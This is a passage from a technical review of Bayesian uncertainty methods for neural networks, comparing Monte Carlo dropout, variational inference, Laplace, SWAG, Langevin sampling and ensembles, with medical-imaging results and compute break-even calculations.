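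The exact posterior has no such limit. Foong and colleagues tested a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network as references. These agreed closely, and both gave markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters, whereas dropout was as confident there as at the data.

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that, for any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance over a bounded region, some dropout network with two hidden layers matches both as closely as desired. In their construction, one group of units supplies the mean. Two more units carry the same signal, but one adds it to the output and the other subtracts it. The pair has no net effect when dropout keeps both or removes both. When dropout removes only one,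 the output moves up or down by the size of the signal, so the signal sets the variance at each input. The result does not hold if dropout also applies to the inputs.

The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it. Foong and colleagues trained networks of different depths and compared their standard deviations with those of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along a line between the clusters. Dropout's standard deviations were often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Greater depth did not help. When the researchers started from parameters that already gave the desired uncertainty, training removed it. They concluded that the training objective at least partly caused the problem.

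They also tested whether the uncertainty was useful for active learning, where it determines which examples to label next. The dataset had 11,934 examples describing naval propulsion systems, each with 14 measurements. Each model started with five labelled examples and received 50 more, one at a time, always the one with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the test errors with those from random selection. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

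| Hidden layers | Dropout: most uncertain | Dropout: random | Gaussian process: most uncertain | Gaussian process: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

Using dropout's uncertainty to choose where to sample tripled the error with one hidden layer and reduced it by about a tenth with three. The Gaussian process cut its own error by about two thirds or more at every depth. The dropout networks missed many clusters because their uncertainty did not decrease in clusters they had already sampled heavily. This is the practical form of the problem that Osband and colleagues described.

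Farquhar and colleagues, including Gal, who had proposed the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, replied to an early version of these results. They pointed out that the theorem for factorised Gaussians concerns continuous outputs and raw class scores, not classification decisions, and that the experiments used at most 55 training points and four layers of 50 units. They also noted that the Gaussian limit becomes very loose with many inputs. In ten dimensions, the variance between clusters could be 1,024 times the average variance at the edges.

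The point about dimensions doesn't help dropout, because its variance in a network with one hidden layer is convex along every line, regardless of the number of inputs. The other points are stronger. Clinical image networks have many layers, and a new photograph almost never lies on a straight line between two training photographs, so the theorem rules out little for them. Farquhar and colleagues also found that depth helped. On a toy problem with a gap in the data, a network with three hidden layers showed higher uncertainty in the gap, unlike a network with one, although Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed more than either. All of this evidence comes from factorised Gaussians, so it supports dropout only indirectly.

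Image classifiers do not necessarily behave better than toy regressions either. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* (Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, 2025) tested variational inference and several other common approximations on synthetic regression and real image classification. The methods updated inconsistently and forgot old data when new data arrived in stages. The abstract does not list dropout among the methods tested, but the results give less reason to expect that approximations of this kind become properly Bayesian on realistic tasks.

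### A comparison with two Bayesian references

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, December 2025) returned to simple regression, this time with two hidden layers, for which the convexity theorem no longer applies. The functions combined a sine wave with a random quadratic curve. The training data were 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap from −0.5 to 0.5 in the middle of the input range. The paper compared a dropout network, with 32 units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.15, against two references: a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights came from the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-adjusting form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

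Both references gave narrow 95% intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. With 50 points and four times as much noise, they became wider overall but still did not widen in the gap. In a test with two inputs, the researchers trained a larger dropout network on 10,000 points outside a circle. The true function oscillated inside the circle, and the network made large errors there, but its variance was about the same as outside.

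The comparison has some weaknesses. Djupskås and colleagues kept the same settings for every dataset size, so they did not test a dropout rate that adapts to the amount of data. The sampled network also used a different nonlinear function from the dropout network. These differences could explain intervals of the wrong overall width, but they poorly explain intervals that barely vary. Foong and colleagues also found similar behaviour with a reference that matched their network. Djupskås and colleagues say the method needs further experiments before anyone rejects it fully.

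They also trained the dropout network several times from different random starts. Each network had nearly constant variance, but their average predictions differed most where data were scarce. Combining the networks therefore gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the data, much like those of the references. The intervals were even closer to the references when the networks were trained without dropout. The improvement evidently came from separate training, as in a deep ensemble, and not from the masks. Training several networks also gives up dropout's main practical advantage, which is that it needs only one training run.

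### What tuning and ranking can rescue

Tuning and validating dropout before use, as its defenders can recommend, can correct the overall scale of the reported uncertainty, but a single factor cannot correct a flat profile. Suppose the reported standard deviation is 0.2 everywhere, while typical errors are 0.2 near the data and 0.6 in a gap. Tripling the reported value makes it right in the gap but three times too large near the data. A developer who has cases only from near the data would see no reason to change it. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same point about recalibration in general, which improves calibration on familiar data but does not by itself enable a model to detect unfamiliar inputs.

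Concrete dropout goes further, because its uncertainty can shrink as the dataset grows. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it does not guarantee how close the result will be to exact inference. The learned dropout rates are also the same for every patient, so they do not directly encode how unusual a patient is. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found in its tests that dropout consistently struggled to detect inputs unlike the training data. The results also varied with training length and network size.

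Selective prediction at a fixed referral rate depends only on the order of the scores, so even a badly scaled score can be useful. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout compressed mutual information into a fairly narrow range, but adds that this might be good enough when only relative scores matter. The paper used a richer approximation because the absolute values also had to be meaningful.

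Dropout has a further advantage in classification that the regression experiments don't show. Predictive entropy is high whenever the average probability across passes is near 50%, and a reasonably calibrated classifier makes many of its errors there. Dropout can therefore rank predictions well by their risk of error even if the disagreement between passes adds almost nothing. So good ranking is weak evidence of a good posterior, and a fair test has to include the entropy of a single pass without dropout as a baseline.

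These objections refute the claim that dropout samples from a faithful posterior. A developer also cannot assume that dropout will warn of unfamiliar inputs, since it failed to do so in problems simple enough to check against better methods. Dropout scores may still help to find wrong predictions. The theorems neither establish this nor rule it out for deep classifiers, so it has to be tested on real clinical tasks.

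## What other ways of sampling weights are there?

With dropout, the developer usually sets the amount of randomness by hand. Other methods use the training data to estimate how much the weights can change before the fit gets worse, then draw weights from that range. The main ones are mean-field variational inference, the last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) defines them all in one scheme, in which each method supplies a distribution over weights and the prediction is the average over S draws from it.

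All four work with the function

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

U(w) is the training loss summed over all examples, plus a penalty from the prior. The posterior is proportional to e^(−U(w)), so weight settings are more plausible where U is low. For example, training might end with one weight at 1.2. If U rises steeply on both sides of that value, only nearby values are plausible, but if U is nearly flat, many other values would fit about as well.

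### Mean-field variational inference

This method stores two numbers for every weight, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To draw a sample, the software computes

w = μ + σε

with a fresh ε from a standard normal distribution for each weight. A weight with μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.05 stays between 1.1 and 1.3 in about 95% of passes.

Training must now find σ as well as μ. As in the dropout derivation, the objective combines the fit to the data with the KL divergence between the fitted distribution q and the prior. With a standard normal prior, the KL term for one weight is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). For μ = 1.2, this is 3.2 when σ is 0.05 and 1.0 when σ is 0.5, so the KL term favours the wider distribution. The data-fit term counteracts this if the extra variation makes the predictions worse. As a result, σ moves towards the prior's value of 1 for a weight that hardly affects the fit, but stays small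 for an important one.

"Mean-field" means every weight varies independently. Weights can't offset one another, which limits how much uncertainty the network can express between clusters of data, as Foong and colleagues proved for networks with one hidden layer. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the method doubles the number of parameters to learn and slows both training and prediction.

In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) chose variational inference for chest, retinal and skin images because it learns a separate variance for each weight. They note that its uncertainty estimates often deteriorate on small or imbalanced datasets, and that it can be overconfident on inputs unlike the training data. To correct this, they add a training penalty for confident errors and uncertain correct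 answers, and rescale the outputs after training. Because the resulting uncertainty depends partly on these corrections, good calibration here is weak evidence that q matches the posterior.

### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation leaves training alone. Once the network has reached its final weights ŵ, the developer computes the curvature of U there, a matrix of second derivatives called H. Close to ŵ, U resembles a parabola:

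U(w) ≈ U(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

Putting this into e^(−U(w)) gives a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. In one dimension, a curvature of 400 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

For a network with 25 million weights, H would have 625 trillion entries. The last-layer version treats only the final layer's weights as random and keeps the earlier layers fixed. If the final layer has 2,000 weights, H has four million entries. The software stores the trained network and one covariance matrix. For each image, it runs the earlier layers once, then samples many versions of the last layer. Some implementations compute the average prediction from a formula instead of sampling.

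Even this limited randomness can reduce extreme confidence. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 4, which a single network converts to a probability of 98%. If the sampled last layers give that score a standard deviation of 4, the average probability is about 82%. If the features entering the last layer then grow tenfold, the score becomes 40 and the single network's probability is practically 100%. But the standard deviation also becomes 40, so the average rises only to about 84%. This counteracts the growth in confidence toward 100% that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks.

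*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses the Laplace approximation to address a similar problem. Without it, the network would become arbitrarily confident when predicting for times far from the observations it had received. The approximation suited the task because it needs no further gradient steps and can be fitted quickly to many small datasets.

The method fails when the earlier layers convert an unfamiliar image into familiar-looking features, because every sampled last layer then responds as it would to a familiar image. The weight distribution can also be too narrow for sampling to change the predictions much. In the sleep-scoring comparison by Sørensen and colleagues, last-layer Laplace reproduced the plain network's results, probably because curvature adds up over training examples, so the sampled weights barely vary when the last layer has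 been fitted to millions of them.

### SWAG

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, estimates the range of plausible weights from the movement of training itself. After ordinary training, the developer continues with a constant learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step. The weights keep moving around the solution, and the software records them at intervals. Their average, w̄, becomes the centre of a normal distribution with covariance

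Σ = ½ (Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank)

The diagonal part holds each weight's own variance over all the recorded settings. The low-rank part uses the last R of them to capture how the weights moved together:

Σ_low-rank = (1/(R − 1)) Σ (w_g − w̄_R)(w_g − w̄_R)ᵀ

Here w̄_R is the average of those R settings, and the sum runs over them. No computer has to build this enormous matrix. The software stores the R deviations as the columns of a matrix D and draws

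w = w̄ + (1/√2) s ⊙ z₁ + (1/√(2(R − 1))) D z₂

where s lists the standard deviations from the diagonal part, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and z₁ and z₂ contain standard normal numbers.

Suppose four records of two weights are (1.1, −0.7), (1.2, −0.8), (1.3, −0.9) and (1.2, −0.8). The weights add up to 0.4 in each record, because a rise in one offsets a fall in the other. SWAG gives them a correlation of −0.57, so it keeps some of the compensation between weights that a good posterior should include. Mean-field variational inference would give them a correlation of zero.

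Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) captures only a small part of the covariance between weights in a large network, because R saved sets of weights describe at most R − 1 directions among millions. A higher learning rate moves the weights further during training and makes the model look more uncertain, even if the data have not changed. In networks with batch normalisation, the stored averages don't match newly drawn weights, so the software has to recompute those averages from training images for each set of weights it draws.

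### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Langevin sampling turns training into the sampler. Each step moves the weights downhill on U and adds random noise:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇Û(wₖ) + √(2η) εₖ

The step size is η, ∇Û is the gradient estimated from a small batch of examples, and εₖ is standard normal noise. The gradient moves the weights towards good solutions, while the noise keeps them from settling. After a warm-up period, the developer saves S complete copies of the weights, spaced apart because neighbouring steps give nearly the same network. To make a prediction, the developer runs the input through each saved copy.

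The noise has the right size only when the steps are small. Even with exact gradients, a weight whose correct standard deviation is 0.05 ends up with a long-run standard deviation of 0.0505 at a step size of 0.0001 and 0.112 at a step size of 0.004. From 0.005 upwards, the weight never settles into a stable range. Small steps keep this error small but require a longer run.

Gradients from small batches add noise of their own. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested language models and found that this noise has heavy tails, meaning that rare errors are very large. In ordinary training, developers often limit such errors by clipping, or capping the size of the gradient, but in Langevin sampling this can change the distribution being sampled. Sahin and colleagues instead take a kind of median of three gradient estimates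 and cap only a fourth estimate's deviation from it. They also shorten the steps where gradients are large.

### One basin or several

A basin is a region of weight settings where U is low, surrounded by settings that fit worse. Training normally ends in one basin, and a different random start can lead to another. Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, last-layer Laplace and SWAG are single-basin methods, which sample around one trained solution. Langevin sampling can cross between basins in theory, but Sahin and colleagues warn that crossings can be prohibitively slow. They also note that their measure of convergence can look good even when the sampler samples the basins in the wrong proportions.

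Multi-basin methods combine several independently trained solutions. The simplest is a deep ensemble, whose M networks amount to M points in weight space, each with probability 1/M. Averaging their predictions has the same form as averaging over posterior samples, but ordinary training searches for low points of U and does not draw from e^(−U(w)). An ensemble therefore does not sample from the true posterior, although *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, states that in principle it does. The ensemble also gives a narrow basin as much weight as a broad one.

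A crude sample from several basins can be more useful than a careful sample from one, because weight settings within a basin tend to give similar predictions, while those from different basins may extrapolate from the training data in different ways. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that methods covering several basins consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. However, training networks separately does not guarantee that their predictions will differ. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, produces a new weight setting that computes exactly the same function. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, cite earlier findings that ensemble members, like other weight samples, often converge to similar functions.

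MultiSWAG trains M networks from different starts and fits a SWAG distribution around each. To draw a sample, it picks one network at random and then draws from that network's distribution. Suppose three networks give average disease probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each network's SWAG distribution. The standard deviation is 24.5 points for the ensemble alone and 25.0 for MultiSWAG. If all three networks averaged 60%, it would be zero for the ensemble and 5 points for MultiSWAG. Adding SWAG matters most where the networks agree.

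In line with this, MultiSWAG ranked best on average for its predicted probabilities in the sleep-scoring study, but it did not consistently beat the plain ensemble. Sørensen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding such local variation to an ensemble improved results on unfamiliar data but worsened them on familiar data.

In the table, P is the number of weights in the network.

| Method | Numbers stored | Change to training | Basins | Main weakness |
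|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 2P | New objective, learns μ and σ | One | Weights cannot offset one another |
| Last-layer Laplace | P plus one covariance matrix | None; curvature computed afterwards | One | Earlier layers stay fixed |
| SWAG | About (R + 2)P | Extra steps at a constant learning rate | One | Width depends on the learning rate |
| Langevin dynamics | S × P | Noise in every step | Usually one | Small steps, slow movement |
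| Deep ensemble | M × P | M separate runs | Several | No variation within a basin |
| MultiSWAG | About M(R + 2)P | M runs, each with extra steps | Several | Needs the most storage |

### Large pretrained models

Many recent medical systems start from a large model that another organisation trained on general or medical data. Sampling all of the model's weights would be impractical, so developers sample only a small part of them.

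The Laplace approximation can be applied to only the last layer or an output module. *L-FUSION* (2025) keeps a pretrained ultrasound model fixed and applies the approximation only to the module that outlines structures in fetal scans. This avoids computing the curvature of the whole model.

Low-rank adapters offer another small set of weights. An adapter leaves a layer's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

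W = W₀ + BA

A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The trainable share of the whole model can be even smaller because developers often adapt only some layers. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, the adapters for the medical model MedGemma-4B had 3.2 million trainable weights, or 0.075% of the total.

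Most of the methods above have a version for adapters. BLoB applies mean-field variational inference to A and trains B as usual, so that W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ ⊙ ε). ScalaBL places a vector of r random numbers between B and A, where r is the rank, so a rank-8 adapter has only eight random numbers per layer. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) takes a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves its loss on reference data almost unchanged. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise depend on the input. Its average weights can be merged into the original model so that one pass takes no more compute than before, but a single merged pass no longer shows any spread.

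*C-LoRA* (2025) described Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family that includes Langevin sampling, as too computationally demanding even for millions of adapter weights. By October 2026, Sahin and colleagues had run Langevin sampling on adapters in language and vision-language models, and it matched or beat the leading alternatives in accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

All these methods keep W₀ fixed. Their samples reflect uncertainty about the adapter given the fine-tuning data, but a mistake the model learned in its original training can appear in every sample.

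### Results on medical tasks

Samplawski and colleagues tested adapters on yes-or-no questions about radiology images from the SLAKE dataset, with 1,681 training questions and 358 test questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 78.9% to 89.2% but worsened the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p for the correct answer, from 0.778 to 0.980. The fine-tuned model was so confident in its few errors that it scored worse than a model that always gave each answer a 50% probability, which would score 0.693.

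The researchers then added increasing noise to the test images, up to a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapters still had low predictive entropy on the questions they got wrong. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace had much higher entropy on their wrong answers, which gave a better warning of errors. Temperature scaling was competitive with these four methods, although it samples no weights and only divides a single network's scores by one number fitted on validation data.

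On the same benchmark's school science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error of 7.9% with either an ordinary adapter or Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble of ten adapters reduced it to 6.5%, BLoB to 3.0% and temperature scaling to 2.8%. Laplace raised it to 42.9%, though its error on another question set was only 7.1%. On a test of common sense with a 4-billion-parameter model, BLoB cut the error from 29.4% to 13.4% with 160 training examples, and from 7.6% to 4.6% with 10,234. Clinical datasets are often small, so sampling may improve calibration more on them than on large public datasets. Samplawski and colleagues nevertheless consider temperature scaling the simpler choice if the only aim is calibration on data similar to the training data.

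A larger medical test used dropout instead of adapters. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, fine-tuned a pretrained image model with about 21 million weights on 137,593 chest radiographs. They used 30 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1. Ranking predictions by their distance from 50% detected errors with an AUC of 0.74, and adding the standard deviation of the passes raised the AUC to 0.77. The gain was statistically clear but small, and was measured on images from a single institution. The study did not compare dropout with variational inference or ensembles.

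### Sampling text is not sampling weights

Language models can give different answers to the same question without any change in their weights. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can ask the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. All ten answers come from one weight setting, so they are not samples from a posterior over the weights.

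If the model answers immediately with yes or no, repeating the question only estimates a probability it has already computed. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% will say yes about six times in ten, and more repeats only bring the proportion closer to 60%. It would produce the same pattern for Patient A, on whom all plausible weight settings agreed, and for Patient B, on whom they ranged from 16% to 99%. The mutual information between the answer and the weights is zero because the weights never vary.

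Running the same model several times can add information when it writes out its reasoning before answering, because different lines of reasoning may reach different answers. *Just how sure are you?* includes two baselines that combine several random passes in this way. Disagreement between the passes may be a sign of an error, but it can't show whether another adapter that fits the training data equally well would answer differently. To measure both sources of variation, a developer can draw several adapters and sample several answers from each. The variation between adapters reflects uncertainty about the weights, and the variation within each adapter reflects the random choice of text.

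## How much computation does sampling save compared with an ensemble?

With dropout, a developer trains one network and stores one set of weights, and the software runs T forward passes for each patient. An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, M stored sets of weights and M passes per patient. Dropout therefore needs less storage and usually less training, but it takes more computation at prediction time whenever T is larger than M. This is usually the case, since ensembles commonly have five networks and recent medical studies of dropout have used 30 to 50 passes.

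Tangsali and colleagues compared dropout with an ensemble on car bodies, an engineering problem and not a medical one. Dropout needed one training run, one stored network and 20 passes per car, while the ensemble needed five training runs, five stored networks and five passes per car. Dropout therefore needed a fifth as many training runs but four times as many passes per prediction. These figures are counts, not measured times, but both methods used the same underlying network, so computing time should roughly follow these ratios.

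The four extra training runs helped little on familiar cars. After rescaling, the ensemble's intervals were no more accurate than dropout's, and both methods ranked the errors within a car about equally well. The ensemble was much better at distinguishing the familiar body style from estate cars, which were absent from the training data (AUC 0.88, compared with 0.65 for dropout). Both methods were near chance for a second new body style that was closer to the familiar one.

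### The break-even number of cases

Let C be the computation for one training run and c the computation for one forward pass. After N cases, the totals are

dropout: C + N T c

ensemble: M C + N M c

Setting these equal gives the break-even number:

N = (M − 1) C / ((T − M) c)

The numerator is the extra training that the ensemble needs, and the denominator is the extra computation that dropout needs for each case. Suppose one training run takes 100 GPU-hours, or 360,000 GPU-seconds, and one pass takes 0.05 GPU-seconds. With five networks and 30 passes,

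N = (4 × 360,000) / (25 × 0.05) = 1,152,000

After about 1.15 million cases, each method has used 580 GPU-hours, and from then on the ensemble uses less computation in total. The inputs are illustrative. The formula applies only when T is greater than M; otherwise, dropout uses less computation for any number of cases.

| Dropout passes (T) | Break-even with five networks, same inputs |
|---|---|
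| 5 | None: dropout always uses less |
| 10 | 5.76 million cases |
| 20 | 1.92 million cases |
| 30 | 1.15 million cases |
| 50 | 0.64 million cases |
| 100 | 0.30 million cases |

A hospital that examines 200 patients a day would need almost 16 years to reach 1.15 million cases, while a national screening programme with a million patients a year would need about 14 months. The count restarts whenever the model is retrained, because each retraining requires one new run for dropout and five for the ensemble.

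The break-even point depends heavily on the ratio of C to c. Güneş (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*, trained small classifiers for medical images in about an hour each on a consumer computer, and one pass of the basic network took 2.1 milliseconds. At those speeds, with five networks and 30 passes, the break-even point is about 274,000 cases. It can be much lower for large three-dimensional scans, because the software may have to process each scan in many blocks. If a pass in the first example took 5 GPU-seconds instead of 0.05, the ensemble would use less computation after about 11,500 cases.

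The formula also holds only if dropout needs a single training run. A developer who tries nine dropout rates, as Mosquera Rojas and colleagues did for brain tumours, trains nine networks, almost twice as many as in a typical ensemble. Ensembles need some tuning too, but they have no dropout rate to choose. Concrete dropout avoids most of the search for a rate.

### Two studies with opposite preferences

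In *Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment*, Ahmed, Parker and colleagues (2026) chose an ensemble partly because dropout needed more computation at prediction time. Their software outlines muscle on a CT slice through the lower back to help detect cachexia, a wasting syndrome common in cancer. The ensemble had ten networks, five from each of two designs. The dropout version ran five networks of one design 20 times each, so an image took 100 passes, compared with ten for the ensemble.

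On 25 test images, the average Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and is 100% for a perfect match, was 96.82% for dropout and 96.96% for the ensemble. Without four noisy or unusual images, the scores were 97.70% and 97.80%. With only 25 images, these differences are too small to choose between the methods, and the median score over all the images was slightly higher for dropout. Computation is a stronger reason to prefer the ensemble, although the tenfold difference arose because the researchers combined dropout with five networks. A single dropout network with 20 passes would have needed only twice as much computation per image as the ensemble.

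The five networks of each design came from cross-validation, in which a developer splits the training data into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part held out for checking. Many medical projects already do this to estimate accuracy, and keeping the five networks as an ensemble then requires no further training. From the first patient onwards, the ensemble therefore uses less computation than 30 dropout passes. Each network is trained on only four fifths of the data, which may slightly reduce accuracy.

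Chavare (2026) reached the opposite preference in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, which trained networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a car crash, using 85 simulated crashes for training and five for testing. Dropout needed one training run and 50 passes per crash, while the ensemble needed ten training runs and ten passes per crash. Training took about 2.6 hours on a T4 GPU for dropout and about ten hours on a much faster A100 for the ensemble. These times are not directly comparable because the GPUs differ. Each ensemble member trained for the same number of epochs as the dropout network, so on equal hardware the ensemble would probably have taken close to ten times as long to train.

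Dropout also gave safer uncertainty bands. Chavare followed one point on the front of the beam and drew a band of two standard deviations on either side of the average prediction, which should contain about 95% of the true positions. The dropout band contained all of them, while the ensemble band contained only 42.2%. In two of the five crashes, nine of the ten networks made almost identical predictions with the same error, so the ensemble band was narrow and missed the true position nearly all the time. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% compared with 4.50% for dropout.

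Five test crashes and one point on the beam are weak evidence about calibration, especially because neighbouring moments in a crash are not independent. The dropout band's complete coverage also suggests that it was somewhat too wide. Tangsali and colleagues used the same family of networks, also with concrete dropout, but found that the ensemble was better calibrated before rescaling. Its 95% intervals covered 68% of the true values, compared with 51% for dropout. Dropout is therefore likely to save training computation on other tasks too, but it may not be better calibrated than an ensemble.

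### Reducing the cost of the passes

Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait for a result but doesn't reduce the total computation. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) copied each photograph ten times and ran the copies through a desktop GPU as one batch, which took less than 100 milliseconds. They describe the prediction time as constant, but this is true only while the GPU has unused capacity, and a server handling many patients at once has little to spare.

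In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), Klein timed batches of images on a small digit-recognition network running on an ARM Cortex-A72, a processor for embedded devices. One image took 0.51 milliseconds, a batch of eight took 0.91 and a batch of 128 took 8.00. If copies of one image behave like different images, eight sampling passes run as a batch would take less than twice as long as one pass, but 128 would take about 16 times as long. Clinical staff will rarely notice such delays, but the delays matter more when staff need a result while the patient waits, as in adaptive radiotherapy.

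Software can affect running time more than the number of passes does. Klein also tested a network fitted by variational inference, using 30 samples and a general-purpose library for probabilistic models. It took 1,196 milliseconds to process ten images, about 1,600 times as long as the 0.75 milliseconds taken by an ordinary network optimised for the same processor. The number of passes alone would explain only a 30-fold difference. Dropout should avoid much of this slowdown because it uses only standard operations, but Klein did not time it.

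Dropout only in the last layers reduces the work itself. The software can compute everything before the first dropout layer once and reuse the result, but it must repeat everything after that point, including any layers without dropout. If the repeated part accounts for a share s of the network's computation, a prediction costs

(1 − s) + s T

passes. With T = 30 and s = 0.02, this is 1.58 passes instead of 30. Dropout then needs less computation per patient than an ensemble of five as long as s is below about 14%, and in that case there is no break-even point.

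This saving can make the uncertainty estimates worse. Gillis and Trappenberg cite earlier work in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on a single softmax output but gave only part of the benefit of an ensemble or of dropout throughout the network. As with last-layer Laplace, a mistake in the earlier features appears in every pass. Omitting dropout from only the first few layers seems less risky. Mobiny and colleagues found that dropout in the initial layers made all three of their network designs less accurate.

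The developer can also run fewer passes. For the skin-lesion classifiers, accuracy peaked after 10, 18 or 27 passes, depending on the design. Uncertainty estimates take more passes to stabilize. For the airflow around one wing section, Tangsali and colleagues found that uncertainty maps from five, ten and 20 passes had rank correlations of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.98 with a map from 40 passes. A clinic could run ten passes for every patient and 40 more for those close to the referral threshold. If one patient in ten needed the extra passes, the average would be 14 passes per patient.

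An ensemble has to store the weights of every model in it. A ResNet-50, a common image network with 23.5 million weights, takes up 94 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and five take up 470. Any hospital server can hold either, but a portable device might not. A model with four billion weights needs 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and five copies need 40, more than many single GPUs can hold. Adapters avoid most of this extra storage. Five adapters of the size used for MedGemma-4B would add less than 0.4% to the stored weights, although the input would still have to pass through the large model once for each adapter. Dropout stores only one model, but running T copies of an image as one batch takes about T times as much memory for intermediate results. A device with little memory has to run the passes in smaller groups, which makes the patient wait longer.

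### Cheaper ensembles

The members of an ensemble can share some of their layers. In a shared-trunk ensemble, one set of early layers processes the image, and several small output modules, called heads, each make a prediction. Klein tested a version in which training pushes the heads' predictions apart on inputs unlike the training data, so that the heads do not all learn the same function. The table gives the times on two embedded processors, in milliseconds per batch.

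| Task and processor | One network | Shared trunk, ten heads | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images, Cortex-A72 | 8.17 | 7.94 | 81.69 |
| Digit images, Cortex-A76 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 25.49 |
| Noisy curve, Cortex-A72 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 9.92 |
| Noisy curve, Cortex-A76 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 4.58 |

For the digit images, ten heads added only 2.7% to the arithmetic operations, because most of them were in the trunk. The slightly shorter time on the A72 presumably reflects differences in how well the software optimised each network. The network for the noisy curve was so small that ten heads tripled its operations. Medical image networks usually have large trunks, so they should resemble the digit network.

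The shared-trunk design needs less computation than five separate networks and performed no worse on the digits, some of which were deliberately ambiguous. Its expected calibration error was 1.0%, compared with 5.0% for the separate networks, and it recognised unfamiliar images slightly better, with an AUC of 0.994 compared with 0.990. But the results depend on how strongly training pushes the heads to differ and on which unfamiliar inputs it uses, and a hospital cannot know in advance what its unfamiliar images will look like. Any mistake in the trunk also affects every head.

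BatchEnsemble shares even more. Every member uses the same weight matrix W, multiplied entry by entry by a simple pattern of its own:

W_m = W ⊙ (r_m s_mᵀ)

Here r_m and s_m are two short lists of trained numbers for member m. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg say the method needs one training run and one batched prediction. Batching saves time, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of members. They also report 2026 work that found that the members made nearly identical predictions and were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The saving is therefore of little use for measuring disagreement.

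Masksembles replaces dropout's fresh random masks with a small fixed set, which the network uses in both training and prediction. The developer chooses how much the masks overlap. As the overlap decreases, the masked networks go from being nearly identical to resembling separate, smaller networks. Training takes one run and prediction takes one pass per mask, so a set of five masks would need as much computation for prediction as a five-member ensemble, but a fifth of the training. Gillis and Trappenberg rate its uncertainty estimates as better than a plain softmax output, worse than a deep ensemble, and level with dropout.

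Snapshot ensembles also use a single training run. The developer repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves a copy of the weights at the end of each cycle. The copies need as much storage and as much computation at prediction time as an ordinary ensemble, and they tend to stay in one basin of the loss.

### Methods that need only one pass

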